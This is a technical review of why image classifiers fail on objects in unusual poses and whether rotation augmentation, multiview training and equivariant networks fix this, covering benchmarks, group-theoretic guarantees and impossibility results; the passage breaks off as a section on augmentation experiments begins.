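# Do rotation augmentation, multiview training and equivariant networks fix pose failures in image recognition?

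## Pose failures, how they are measured, and what would count as a fix

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, usually with a confidence between 0 and 1. Modern classifiers are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples. ImageNet has for years been the standard source of these examples, and its main training set holds 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Networks trained on it do well on new photographs of the same sort, but much worse when a familiar object lies on its side or its underside faces the camera.

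In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2019) tested Google's Inception-v3 classifier on a computer-rendered school bus. When the bus was upright and seen from the front, the classifier labeled it "school bus" with confidence 1.0. In two unusual poses, it labeled the same 3D model "garbage truck" (0.99) and "punching bag" (1.0). It labeled a real photograph of an overturned school bus "snowplow" (0.92). Most such pictures contain enough information to identify the object, since people do it well. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka and Abbas, 2024) found that humans excelled at this task, while nearly all the networks tested were brittle, except Google's Gemini 1.5.

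### Pose, viewpoint and two kinds of rotation

An object's pose is its orientation relative to the camera, and the viewpoint is the camera's position and direction relative to the object. Moving a camera from the side of a mug to above it changes both the viewpoint and the pose, even though the mug hasn't moved. Tipping the mug towards a fixed camera gives much the same view of it, against a different background.

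An in-plane rotation is a turn about the camera's line of sight. A quarter turn clockwise, for example, moves the object's right side to the bottom of the picture. The rotation reveals no new surface to the camera, and any photo editor can make the new picture from the old one. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (Abbas and Deny, 2022) distinguishes between turning the object alone, in front of a background that stays upright, and turning the whole photograph.

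An out-of-plane rotation is a turn about any other axis. If the mug tips forward, its inside appears and its base goes out of sight. From straight below, it looks like a disc with a handle sticking out. No photo editor can calculate that picture from the side view, which has no pixels of the base. *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives this as the reason viewpoint is much harder to handle than the flat transformations (shifts, turns, reflections) that most earlier work covered.

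Some out-of-plane views are ambiguous. Abbas and Deny point out that a jeep seen from below could be almost any car. A fix therefore shouldn't be expected to reach perfect accuracy on every pose.

### Posed photographs

In ordinary test sets, objects appear in whatever pose the photographer happened to shoot, and people tend to photograph chairs upright. In a controlled-pose test, the makers choose or sample the pose. The best-known one built from real photographs is ObjectNet, published in 2019. To build it, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues paid workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to photograph objects in their own homes.

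An app described an object to workers in a few words, without a picture, to avoid steering them towards a typical-looking example. It then showed a box with labelled faces (the front and top of a chair, for example), animated the box from its normal position into the assigned one, and laid the final box over the camera image so that the worker could line up the object. The researchers sampled each assignment at random from 50 rotations, three viewpoints (from above, at 45 degrees, from the side) and four kinds of room. Workers got within about 20 degrees of the assigned rotation. The researchers kept 50,000 of the 95,824 photographs, in 313 classes of household object. ImageNet shares 113 of those classes, so an ImageNet classifier can be tested on them without further training. The licence forbids training on the images.

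Barbu and colleagues tested six networks, published between 2012 and 2018, on ObjectNet. Their accuracy was 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on the same 113 classes in ImageNet. In a preliminary check with seven annotators, human accuracy on ObjectNet was about 95%.

Those machine scores are out of date. *The Robustness Limits of SoTA Vision Models to Natural Variation* (Ibrahim, Garrido and colleagues, 2022) describes CLIP, a model trained on images together with their captions, as having significantly outperformed earlier models on tests such as ObjectNet. The photographs are still used, for instance as one of the robustness tests in *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026).

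The 40 to 45 points also include the effect of the unusual rooms, not just the changes in rotation and viewpoint that alter the pose. Barbu and colleagues tried to separate the three effects for one network, ResNet-152, and report a difference between the best and worst settings of 20 points for rotation, 15 for viewpoint and 15 for background. These figures are probably too high, because the team ranked the settings from best to worst within each class before averaging over classes. That procedure yields a difference even if the setting has no effect, because with roughly 40 photographs per class in each kind of room, one room will come out ahead by luck.

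Clutter also lowers accuracy on ObjectNet. In *Contemplating real-world object classification*, Borji (2021) drew boxes around the target objects in the 18,574 photographs from the classes shared with ImageNet and gave the classifiers only what was inside the box. Accuracy was 10 to 15 points higher than the original figures, and 20 to 30 points higher than on full images run through the same code. Accuracy on bananas rose from 27% to 70%. A large gap to ImageNet remained, so the pose problem did not disappear, but ObjectNet alone is not enough to measure its size.

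### Rendered objects and searched-for views

With a 3D model and a renderer (software that draws the model from any angle), a researcher can set an object's pose precisely without changing anything else in the picture. Alcorn and colleagues bought about 100 models and kept the 30 best. To check whether unrealistic rendering might cause errors, they first rendered 36 ordinary views of each object. Inception-v3 classified 83% of these correctly, compared with 77% of ImageNet photographs. They then rendered each object in random poses, and the classifier was right on 3% of them for the median object.

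Some of the failures behind that number are failures on small objects, because "pose" in the paper covers position and distance as well as orientation, and the classifier was right mostly when the object was close to the camera. Another experiment isolates orientation by starting from poses that the classifier got right and changing only one of the three angles that define orientation. A random new pitch led to an error 83% of the time, a new roll 81% and a new yaw 69%. A pitch change of about 8 degrees was typically enough to cause an error.

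Rendered tests can therefore isolate pose, which posed photographs cannot fully do. ObjectPose, which Abbas and Deny built with the same method, varies the angle against fixed backgrounds. However, rendered images are less realistic than photographs, and the tests usually include few objects.

Random poses give an average. For a safety question one may care more about the worst case, and that calls for a search. ViewFool, a 2022 method, does this for viewpoints. Dong, Ruan and colleagues, in *ViewFool*, first train a neural radiance field on about 100 pictures of an object; this is a small network that can then draw the object from new camera positions. Next they look for a distribution $p(v)$ of camera settings $v$ (three angles and three shifts, within set limits) that solves

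$$\max_{p(v)} \; \mathbb{E}_{p(v)}\big[L(f(R(v)), y)\big] + \lambda H(p(v))$$

Here $R(v)$ is the image rendered from view $v$, $f$ is the classifier, $y$ is the correct label and $L$ is the loss, which is large when the classifier is badly wrong. The entropy $H$ favors a wider distribution of views, so that the search returns a region of bad views instead of a single isolated one, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the entropy. ResNet-50, a standard network, misclassified 54% of random views within the limits and 89% of views from the searched distribution.

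Views found this way are called adversarial viewpoints. Dong and colleagues built a test called ImageNet-V from 10,000 of them, covering 100 objects on a white background. Ruan and colleagues later built ImageNet-V+, which is about ten times as large. Of 40 classifiers, most scored 70 to 80% on natural views of the same objects, and none reached 50% on ImageNet-V. A test built by searching for bad views shows that they exist and roughly how bad they are, but not how often a camera would capture them. It is also biased towards views that fool the network used to guide the search, here ResNet-50.

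Dong and colleagues also tried the method on eight physical objects, filming each from around the view the search had found. The classifier misclassified seven of them in 81 to 100% of frames and the eighth, an orange, in none. Alcorn and colleagues likewise found much higher accuracy on ball-shaped objects, so the choice of objects affects any pose score.

### The three remedies

Of the three methods, rotation augmentation requires the fewest resources. The software turns each training image by a random angle and keeps its label, so the training examples include, for example, mugs at every tilt. Each turn rotates the whole photograph within its own plane.

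Multiview training uses several photographed or rendered images of the same object from different viewpoints, all with the same label. These images can show the object's underside, which augmentation cannot, but they are scarce for most classes. One variant focuses on adversarial viewpoints.

Equivariant networks build the symmetry into the network's design and leave the training images unchanged. A function $f$ is invariant to a transformation $T$ if $f(Tx) = f(x)$. For example, a classifier that is invariant to rotation still outputs "mug" when the photograph is turned. A function is equivariant if $f(Tx) = T'f(x)$, where $T'$ is a known change that matches $T$. For example, if $f$ outputs a map of where the mug's handle is, a quarter turn of the photograph produces a quarter turn of the map. The designer picks a group, which is a set of transformations that can be combined and undone without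 leaving the set (such as the four quarter turns), and builds layers that are equivariant to it. A last step then discards the orientation, which makes the label invariant.

Ruan and colleagues define viewpoint invariance with a similar equation, $f(I(v_1)) = f(I(v_2))$ for any two viewpoints, where $I(v)$ is the image taken from $v$. The similarity is a little misleading, because a rule $T$ can convert a photograph into its rotated version, and a designer can build that rule into the network, but no rule on pixels can convert a photograph of a mug's side into one of its underside.

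### Why a smaller pose gap can be bad news

The pose gap is accuracy on usual poses minus accuracy on unusual poses, in percentage points. It is the natural thing to report, and it is easy to misread. Suppose a classifier has a gap of 40 points and two remedies are on offer:

| | Usual poses | Unusual poses | Pose gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No remedy | 90% | 50% | 40 |
| Remedy A | 70% | 45% | 25 |
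| Remedy B | 91% | 60% | 31 |

Remedy A leaves the smallest gap between accuracy on upright objects and accuracy on other poses, but the gap shrank because upright accuracy fell, and the classifier is now worse on every pose. Remedy B is the only one worth using, even though it leaves a wider gap.

A smaller pose gap doesn't always mean better accuracy on unusual poses. Ibrahim and colleagues froze eleven pretrained networks, trained only a simple final layer on top of each, and tested them on rendered objects that the layer had not been trained on. MAE, a network pretrained to fill in missing patches of images, had by far the smallest pose gap, at 13.8 points, compared with 42.4 for CLIP. But MAE's accuracy was only 21.1% on usual poses and about 7% on unusual ones, while CLIP's was 72.2% and about 30%. When Ibrahim and colleagues retrained all of MAE's layers, its gap rose to 50.5 points,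 but its accuracy on unusual poses tripled to about 23%.

They conclude that this fuller retraining hurts robustness, since the average pose gap over the eleven networks grew from 42 to 50 percentage points. But subtracting the gaps from the accuracies they report shows that average accuracy on unusual poses rose slightly, from 30.2% to 32.7%. Whether the retraining did harm therefore depends on whether robustness is measured by the gap or by accuracy on unusual poses.

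Raw accuracy on the hard test can also mislead, because a network that is better in general will score higher there too. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) proposes two numbers to be read together. The effective robustness of a network $f$ is $\mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$, where $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is accuracy on the standard test, $\mathrm{acc}_2$ is accuracy on the shifted test, and $\beta$ gives the shifted accuracy expected from ordinary networks with the same standard accuracy. Relative robustness is $\mathrm{acc}_2(f') - \mathrm{acc}_2(f)$, the change in shifted accuracy when a remedy turns $f$ into $f'$. A useful remedy needs both to be positive. On one test made from video frames, networks trained to resist tiny pixel changes averaged +6.7 points of effective robustness, but the ResNet-50 versions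 averaged −8.5 points of relative robustness, which means the training lowered their shifted accuracy on average.

Few pose studies report effective robustness, because fitting $\beta$ requires many comparison networks. A workable substitute is to look at both accuracies whenever a study gives them and to treat a gap alone as weak evidence.

### What a fix would have to do

A fix should above all raise accuracy on out-of-plane rotation. Recognizing objects in turned photographs is useful for aerial and microscope images, which have no natural "up", but it would not have been enough to recognize the overturned bus if the camera was facing its roof.

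The gain should also carry over to objects that were not in the training set. Alcorn and colleagues retrained AlexNet, an older network, with misclassified poses of their 30 objects added to the ImageNet photographs. Its error rate on new random poses of those objects fell from 99.7% to 6.7%, but on seven held-out objects it fell only from 99.8% to 89.2%. The network had mostly learned the 30 objects, so testing only on those would have made the problem look nearly solved.

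Extending pose robustness to new classes is harder than extending it to new objects. For example, a network might get many views of mugs and chairs in training but only upright views of kettles, and then have to recognize a kettle on its side. How much data multiview training needs depends on whether networks can do this, because nobody has pictures of every class from every angle.

A fix should also be tested on real photographs. A network can learn patterns specific to one renderer or to objects on blank backgrounds, so a gain on rendered images may not carry over to a photograph taken in a kitchen.

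The last considerations are how much accuracy a fix loses on ordinary photographs and how much computing time it needs. Accuracy matters more because most photographs are ordinary. If 95 in 100 show usual poses, a fix that loses 2 percentage points on those has to gain 38 on the rest to break even. Dong and colleagues list the heavy computation needed to train radiance fields and search for views among the limitations of their method.

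## What mathematics can and cannot guarantee about rotation

Of the three remedies, only equivariance guarantees anything about an individual network before testing. The guarantee covers in-plane rotation at the angles the designer built in. The same guarantee is impossible for out-of-plane rotation because a single image does not contain enough information. Augmentation also has a guarantee, but it applies only to the average of many networks.

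### Group actions

A group, such as the four quarter turns, acts on a set of pictures if each element $g$ sends each picture $x$ to exactly one picture $gx$, and two rules hold. The element that does nothing must leave $x$ unchanged, and doing $h$ and then $g$ must give the same picture as doing the combined turn $gh$, so $g(hx) = (gh)x$. Whether out-of-plane rotation acts on pictures in this sense depends on the "exactly one" condition.

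A function $f$ is equivariant to a group of transformations if $f(gx) = g'f(x)$ for every $g$ in the group, where $g'$ is the matching action on the outputs. Invariance is the special case $f(gx) = f(x)$. A classifier's final output should be invariant, but Cohen and Welling (2016) argue in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks* against imposing invariance in earlier layers. If every feature is invariant, later layers can't use how the parts are arranged relative to each other. For example, the network would classify a handle and a body as a mug however the handle was attached.

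### A convolution for the four quarter turns

An ordinary convolutional layer holds a set of filters, which are small grids of learned numbers. It lays each filter over every position in the picture, multiplies the overlapping numbers and adds the products. The sums form a feature map. If the picture shifts, the map shifts with it, so the layer is equivariant to shifts. It is not equivariant to rotations, because a filter that responds to horizontal edges will mostly miss the same edges once they are vertical.

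Cohen and Welling's repair rests on a small identity. Turning the picture and then applying a filter gives the same result as applying the filter turned the opposite way to the original picture, and then turning the map. So if a layer applies all four turned copies of each filter, a turned picture produces the same four maps as before, each one turned, in a different order. In symbols, the first layer computes

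$$[x \star \psi](g) = \sum_{y} x(y)\,\psi(g^{-1}y)$$

where $y$ runs over pixels, $\psi$ is the filter, and $g$ runs over every combination of a shift and a quarter turn. The output has two position axes and a third axis for orientation, with four entries.

A patch of four pixels has 5 and 1 in its top row and 0 and 2 in its bottom row. A clockwise quarter turn changes the top row to 0 and 5 and the bottom row to 2 and 1. A filter has 1 and 2 in its top row and zeros in its bottom row.

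| Copy of the filter | Top row | Bottom row | Response to the patch | Response to the turned patch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not turned | 1, 2 | 0, 0 | 7 | 10 |
| Turned 90° | 0, 1 | 0, 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Turned 180° | 0, 0 | 2, 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Turned 270° | 2, 0 | 1, 0 | 10 | 2 |

The turn moved each response one place along the orientation axis without changing its value. The maximum response is 10 before and after the turn, so taking the maximum over that axis gives an invariant number. This works for any filter values, so it is true before and after training, and on pictures unlike anything in the training set.

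From the second layer on, the input has an orientation axis, so the filters need one too. The layer rotates such a filter by turning it in the plane and moving its entries one place along the orientation axis. A filter can then detect, for example, a horizontal edge above a vertical one, in any of four overall orientations, without confusing it with two parallel edges. The network pools over orientation and position only after the last convolution.

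Turning the small filters takes almost no computation. The convolution takes about as much computation as an ordinary one with the enlarged set of filters. In their experiments with quarter turns, Cohen and Welling halved the number of filters per layer to keep the number of learned parameters roughly constant.

### Angles that miss the pixel grid

The argument above applies only when a rotation moves every pixel exactly onto a pixel position. Quarter turns of a square grid do this. A 45-degree turn, however, moves the pixel that starts one step right of the centre to a point 0.71 steps right of the centre and 0.71 steps above it. There is no pixel at that point, so software has to interpolate by mixing the values of neighbouring pixels.

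Rotations that use interpolation don't form a proper group action. For example, if a black picture has one pixel of value 1 next to its centre, then after two 45-degree turns with the common bilinear interpolation, the pixel that should have the value 1 has 0.38, and the rest of the light has spread to its neighbours. Two interpolated 45-degree turns therefore don't equal one 90-degree turn, so no network can be exactly equivariant to them.

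In practice, the loss of consistency is modest. Gerken and Kessel (2024), in *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles*, trained networks on small pictures of clothing and counted how many rotated copies of an unfamiliar picture got the same label as the original. An equivariant network built for quarter turns gave all 4 copies the same label as the original. Versions built for finer steps averaged 7.7 of 8 copies and 15.1 of 16.

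### Position encodings in transformers

Vision transformers, which have replaced convolutional networks in much of computer vision, cut the picture into square patches and exchange information between all of them. This operation, self-attention, ignores the order of the patches, so on its own it can't distinguish a photograph from a copy with the patches shuffled. Designers therefore add position encodings, which are numbers that represent each patch's location, and the standard encodings break rotation symmetry.

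An absolute encoding gives each position its own learned vector. After a quarter turn clockwise, the patch from the top left corner sits at the top right and receives a different vector, with no fixed relation to the old one. A relative encoding depends only on the displacement between two patches, so shifts don't change it, as *REViT* (Zaheer, Holston and Park, 2026) explains. But the same turn changes "two patches to the right" into "two patches down", which has a different encoding.

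Fu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Vanilla Group Equivariant Vision Transformer*, repair the absolute position encoding by giving the same vector to all positions that quarter turns map onto one another. On a four-by-four grid of patches, with rows and columns numbered from 0, the positions (0,1), (1,3), (3,2) and (2,0) share one vector. The contents of the patches also turn, so Fu and colleagues use a group convolution, instead of the usual step, to convert patches into vectors. Zaheer and colleagues drop position encodings and recover position from convolutions.

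### Why out-of-plane rotation does not act on pictures

Everything so far relied on $gx$, the turned picture, being something one can compute from $x$. For out-of-plane rotation it is not.

No rule $T$ can turn every picture of an object into the picture of that object after a quarter turn about its vertical axis. For example, a plain mug seen from the side, with its handle hidden directly behind it, looks identical to a beaker of the same size and glaze. Call this shared picture $x$. After a quarter turn, the mug's picture shows a handle and the beaker's doesn't. $T(x)$ would have to equal both new pictures, but a function has only one value for each input. *Limitations of non model-based vision*, a page from an online dissertation, illustrates the point with a cylinder and a truncated cone, which can look the same end-on and differ from the side.

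Even when every picture shows the same known object, rotations may not have a well-defined action on the pictures. *Defining an action of SO(d)-rotations on images generated by projections* (Legendre, Dao Duc and Miolane, 2022) models a picture as a see-through projection of the object, as in an X-ray, and proves that rotations act on the object's pictures if and only if any two poses that look the same still look the same after every further turn. A sphere meets this condition, but an ordinary opaque mug does not, because its handle can be hidden at several slightly different angles, and the same further turn then reveals it in different places.

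Legendre and colleagues also tested a pose-estimation network on flat shapes projected onto a line. It estimated pose correctly, up to a mirror image, for a shape chosen so that every pose looks different, but it confused pairs of poses for two shapes without that property.

Rotation about the line of sight is the exception, because it only turns the image within its own plane. The guarantee from a network that is equivariant in two dimensions therefore covers the mug turned on its side with the same surface facing the camera, but not the mug seen from below. Using more filter copies or finer angles doesn't extend the guarantee to that view.

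*Equivariant Single View Pose Prediction Via Induced and Restricted Representations* (Howell, Klee and colleagues, 2023) partly gets around this problem by converting the features of a picture into a pattern on a sphere. Three-dimensional rotations act on a sphere, so all later layers can be equivariant to them. But the network has to learn this conversion, and the mathematics constrains it only for in-plane rotations. If it maps the mug's underside to the wrong pattern, the later layers will rotate the wrong pattern. The same group's earlier design, in *Image to Icosahedral Projection for SO(3) Object Reasoning from Single-View Images* (Klee, Biza and colleagues, 2022), is only "approximately equivariant" for this reason. Such layers may well help a network learn, but they can't guarantee anything about a side of the object the network hasn't seen.

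### No formula works for all objects

However, a classifier only has to give the same answer for every view, without drawing the turned view. So perhaps a function could be invariant to viewpoint even without a group action on pictures.

In 1992, Moses and Ullman proved in *Limitations of Non Model-Based Recognition Schemes* that no function that gives the same value to all views of each object can tell arbitrary objects apart. They treat an object as a set of points in space and a picture as its projection. If two objects share a single view, the function must give the same value to all views of both. In outline, a mug with its handle hidden shares a view with a beaker, and a beaker seen from straight below shares a view with a plate, so all three get the same value. Moses and Ullman show that such chains connect any two objects, so the function must be constant.

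The function must still be constant even if it is allowed to fail on up to about 14% of viewing directions for each object, provided that the directions it fails on are similar for very similar objects. *Lunar Crater Identification in Digital Images (2020)* uses algebraic geometry to derive a related result. Six or more points in space have properties that do not change with viewpoint, but no formula of the usual algebraic kind can recover any of these properties from one picture of arbitrary points.

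The theorem concerns a function fixed in advance for all possible objects. Moses and Ullman contrast it with a "model-based" function, which depends on the particular objects to be recognized, and they can construct a useful function of that kind for any given set of objects. A trained classifier is model-based in this broad sense, because its weights depend on its training pictures, so the theorem does not limit its accuracy over 1,000 classes. The theorem does rule out getting viewpoint invariance from the architecture alone. A network has to learn from data, for example, that a mug seen from below looks like a disc with a handle sticking out.

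### What knowledge of the class can still supply

Restricting the class of objects helps to different degrees. For mirror-symmetric objects, such as most cars and chairs, an invariant exists. Put two matching points at $(a_i, y_i, z_i)$ and $(-a_i, y_i, z_i)$. If a distant camera photographs the object after any rotation, the horizontal distance between the two points in the picture is $2s\,r\,a_i$, where $s$ is the scale and $r$ depends only on the rotation. Both factors are the same for every pair, so they cancel in the ratio of two such distances. If a car's wing mirrors are 1.8 metres apart and its headlights 1.2, the ratio is 1.5 from every direction where the camera can see all four points and the distances aren't zero. Moses and Ullman prove that an invariant function for symmetric objects can depend only on these ratios.

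Belonging to a class of similar shapes, on the other hand, does not help by itself. For all objects sufficiently close to some prototype, as faces are, they again find that only constant functions qualify. That result concerns telling one member of the class from another, such as two faces. The theorem doesn't rule out telling a face from a chair, which is an easier problem.

Surface markings can also help identify an object, but only while they are visible, as when the writing on a mug faces the camera. *Matching Through Features and Features Through Matching (2012)* reports that invariants of a surface's appearance exist wherever nothing blocks the view, but that they make up a small part of the image and may not be enough to distinguish scenes.

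Most of the information a classifier can use is statistical. It can label a disc with a protruding handle as a mug without certainty, because few other household objects look like that. *Learning View Generalization Functions* (Breuel, 2007) proposes learning from a set of example objects how views of one object relate to each other, then using this to recognize a new object from one or a few views. On simulated bent paperclips and a standard set of object photographs, a fairly small number of examples was enough to learn something useful. If ordinary networks also learn how views relate, multiview training on some classes could improve recognition of others.

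### What augmentation optimizes

Rotation augmentation leaves the network as it is and changes what training minimizes:

$$\min_f \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim q}\big[L(f(R_\theta x_i), y_i)\big]$$

Here $R_\theta$ turns picture $x_i$ by the angle $\theta$, $q$ is the distribution of angles, $y_i$ is the label and $L$ is the loss. The training loss is an average, so it can be low even if the network fails at a few angles. Angles that $q$ never produces don't enter the formula. If training turns pictures by up to 30 degrees, two networks that differ only on pictures turned by 90 degrees have the same training loss.

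In a small demonstration in *Latent Equivariant Operators for Robust Object Recognition*, Dinh and Deny (2026) trained a classifier on handwritten digits at five of ten evenly spaced angles, from −72 to 72 degrees. Accuracy was high in that range and fell sharply outside it. The obvious solution here is to train on all the angles, since the extra views can be made by rotating the existing images. Out-of-plane views can't be made this way and require photographing or rendering each object again.

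### When only some classes turn

The practical question for multiview training is therefore whether a network trained on every view of some classes can extend what it learned to classes with few views. In *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, Perin and Deny (2024) study this question in the simplest setting, in-plane rotations of digits, and mostly find that networks can't.

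Their theory relies on a known simplification. As a network's layers become infinitely wide, training becomes equivalent to kernel regression, provided the initial weights are suitably scaled. The kernel measures the similarity between two pictures, and the architecture fixes it before training. The prediction for a new picture is a weighted sum of its similarities to the training pictures.

Consider two objects, labelled +1 and −1, each at $N$ evenly spaced angles, and leave one picture out of the training set. Perin and Deny assume that the table of similarities between all $2N$ pictures has a cyclic pattern, so that each row is the previous row moved along by one. The prediction error on the missing picture is then

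$$\varepsilon = \frac{\lambda_N^{-1}}{\langle \lambda^{-1} \rangle}$$

The $\lambda$s are the table's eigenvalues. Each measures how strongly similarity supports a pattern of labels around the cycle. $\lambda_N$ belongs to the correct pattern, which alternates between the two objects, and the denominator averages over all patterns. The classification is right if $\varepsilon$ is below 1.

In a toy example with invented numbers, objects A and B each have two pictures, upright and upside down. The network trains on the upright A and both pictures of B, and is tested on the upside-down A. Suppose every picture has similarity 1 to itself, 0.8 to the other picture of the same object and 0.2 to both pictures of the other object. The eigenvalues are 2.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 1.4, with 1.4 for the alternating pattern. The error is 0.26, and the network correctly answers A. Now suppose an upside-down A looks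 more like B than like an upright A, with similarities of 0.2 within an object and 0.5 between objects. The eigenvalues become 2.2, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2, with 0.2 for the alternating pattern. The error rises to 2.5, and the network answers B.

In both cases the training data include an example of an object keeping its label when turned upside down, but this made no difference to A. Only similarity between pictures mattered, which is the core of Perin and Deny's result. Such a network succeeds if the classes are far apart or the sampled angles are so dense that the missing picture has close neighbours. It fills gaps between nearby examples and has no mechanism for transferring the symmetry itself from one object to another. The exception is an architecture already invariant to the turn, whose error is exactly zero.

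Their experiments with ordinary networks of finite size were consistent with this. They trained three kinds (a plain network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer) on digits at eight angles, leaving out the upright pose of one digit. Accuracy on the missing pose was far below accuracy on other test pictures, and more than 1,000 passes through the data didn't improve it. Training on more angles gradually raised accuracy, with no sudden jump that would suggest the network had learned the rule.

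It is unclear how far this extends to large image classifiers, because the exact formula assumes two objects, one missing picture and a kernel that never changes. Digits don't quite satisfy the cyclic assumption, so Perin and Deny average the table to force it, and check by experiment that the predictions still fit. The predictions fit well for most architectures, but less well for a convolutional network that averages over all positions at the end, which made surprisingly small errors on turned digits. More importantly, real networks change how they measure similarity as they train. Perin and Deny say they cannot rule out that this lets some networks learn a symmetry, or that results differ on data such as ImageNet. If standard networks fail at in-plane rotation, Perin and Deny do not expect them to manage out-of-plane rotation, which is a reasonable guess but unproven.

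So the theory predicts that views of mugs should help with kettles only to the extent that kettles resemble mugs. Testing this requires experiments on objects.

### Ensembles trained on every turn

Much stronger guarantees are possible if every class does appear at every angle. A deep ensemble averages the outputs of networks trained from different random starting weights. Gerken and Kessel prove that with full augmentation this average is exactly equivariant throughout training and for every input, including pictures unlike the training data.

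The proof uses the same kernel description. For the architectures it covers, rotating both images in a pair together leaves their similarity unchanged. With full augmentation, rotating the whole training set only reorders it. A rotated test image therefore has the same similarities to the training images as before, but in a different order. Because rotated copies share a label, the weighted sum is unchanged.

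The assumptions are demanding:

- The group is finite and acts on the pictures, and the training set contains every picture at every turn in the group.
- The layers are infinitely wide, and training minimizes squared error.
- The ensemble is an average over infinitely many starting points.

*Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (2024) removes some of these restrictions. Its proofs apply to networks of finite width, to continuous groups such as all in-plane rotations, and to augmentation at random angles. Intuitively, each set of starting weights has an equally likely counterpart with all the filters rotated. On symmetric data, the two networks remain rotated copies of each other throughout training, so their biases toward particular orientations cancel when their outputs are averaged.

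They don't cancel in a single network. In one of Gerken and Kessel's tests, on a simple physics problem with quarter-turn symmetry, single networks' predictions on unfamiliar inputs varied across the four rotations by 82% of a typical value. For large ensembles of wide networks, the variation was about 0.8%. In the clothing experiment, one augmented network gave a consistent label to 12.8 of 16 rotated copies on average. An ensemble of 100 averaged 15.2, about the same as the equivariant network. Under the theory's bound for finite ensembles, halving the permitted deviation takes four times as many networks.

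A network can be consistent without being accurate. The unfamiliar pictures in the clothing test were digits, for which a clothing classifier has no right answer, and a network that labeled every picture a sandal would get the maximum score of 16. The theorem doesn't conflict with Perin and Deny's result, because it assumes that every class is rotated in training, while they study what happens when one isn't. Neither version of the theorem helps with out-of-plane rotation, because both start from a group that acts on the pictures.

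### Sixes and nines

Invariance can also cause errors. A printed 6 turned upside down is a 9, so a classifier that is invariant to half turns must give both the same label and get at least one wrong.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, turn this into a theorem. Sort all pictures into orbits, where an orbit is a picture together with all its turned versions. An invariant classifier gives one label to each orbit. The best it can do is choose the most frequent label there, and it is wrong on the rest:

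$$\text{error} \;\ge\; \sum_{\text{orbits } O} \min_{y} \, P(x \in O \text{ and the label of } x \text{ is not } y)$$

With ten equally common digits, 6 and 9 each make up 10% of the pictures, so the error is at least 10%, however much data or training the classifier gets. If sixes made up 15% and nines 5%, the classifier should answer 6 for both, and the minimum error would be the 5% of pictures that are nines.

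On printed digits, Wang and colleagues compared an ordinary convolutional network with one invariant to quarter turns and mirror reflections. Overall accuracy was 96.6% for the ordinary network and 92.5% for the invariant one. Accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.1% on sixes and from 96.1% to 76.2% on nines, but barely changed on most other digits. The invariant network exceeded the theoretical ceiling of 90%, probably because in some fonts a turned 9 does not look exactly like a 6. On handwritten digits, overall accuracy fell less, from 98.2% to 96.2%, and some of the loss was on 2s and 5s, which can look alike after a reflection.

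For household objects this forced loss should be small, because an object's name rarely depends on which way up it is. An upside-down mug is still a mug. Orientation does matter for arrows and letters, and it helps distinguish a few pairs of objects, such as a bowl and a lampshade.

The constraint can still hurt performance when the bound is zero. If turned versions of an object never occur in the data, the theorem predicts no loss, but the network cannot use orientation as a cue. Wang and colleagues constructed an example of this harm, in which a simulated robot had to push one object left and another right in a workspace whose two sides were different shades of grey. A network with built-in left-right symmetry succeeded 71.5% of the time, compared with 99.5% for an ordinary one. Their theory does not yet predict when such a constraint helps or harms.

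### Partial and learned invariance

The usual reply to the 6-and-9 problem is that invariance can be partial. The simplest version keeps the equivariant layers but omits the pooling over orientations. The orientation axis then still encodes which way up the shape is, so a final layer that uses this axis can separate 6 from 9. But the network is no longer guaranteed to give a turned mug the same label as an upright one.

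A more selective approach limits the range of angles. For example, turning digits by up to 60 degrees gives tolerance to sloping handwriting without turning a 6 into a 9. *Learning Invariances in Neural Networks from Training Data* (Benton, Finzi and colleagues, 2020) describes the best-known method for finding the range automatically. The method averages the network's predictions over randomly turned copies of the picture and learns the width of the range along with the network's other parameters. The training objective favours a wide range, but the loss rises if the range is wide enough to confuse sixes with nines, so the learned range stays below that point.

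The range of rotation can also differ between classes. Wang and colleagues cite methods that choose the augmentation separately for each class or even each picture, so that a 0 or an 8 can be rotated by any angle but a 6 only slightly. Other designs relax equivariance inside the layers by letting the rotated copies of a filter differ from one another where that fits the data better, so the symmetry is an initial bias rather than a strict requirement.

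Dinh and Deny go further by training a network to learn the transformation itself. The network converts a picture into a list of numbers and learns an operation on that list that corresponds to one step of rotation. Given a new picture, it applies the operation different numbers of times, picks the result that best matches stored examples in the standard pose, and classifies that result. This method is a form of canonicalisation. The network was trained on the same five of ten angles as the ordinary classifier, which had failed this test, and kept nearly the same accuracy at all ten. In principle the operation could represent an out-of-plane turn, because it acts on the list of numbers rather than on pixels. So far they have tested it only on digits, leaving out the 9 to avoid confusion with the 6.

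All these methods give up some of the certainty that made equivariance attractive. A learned range or operation is only as reliable as the evidence for it, and a collection of upright photographs contains no evidence about whether an upside-down kettle is still a kettle. With such data, the outcome depends on the designer's built-in preference for wide ranges, which is again an assumption made in advance.

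## Experiments with rotated training images

Rotation augmentation closes most of the accuracy gap between upright and rotated photographs. In the cleanest recent comparison, it lowered accuracy on upright photographs by about 1.5 percentage points, but other experiments found losses of 8 to 10 points. These results all concern in-plane rotation, and none of the photograph experiments below measured accuracy on objects turned out of plane.

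### How to rotate a training set

The software rotates a training image by a new random angle each time the image is used, so over many passes through the data the network trains on each photograph at many angles.

The range of angles is usually either about 30 degrees each way, roughly what a carelessly held camera produces, or the full circle.

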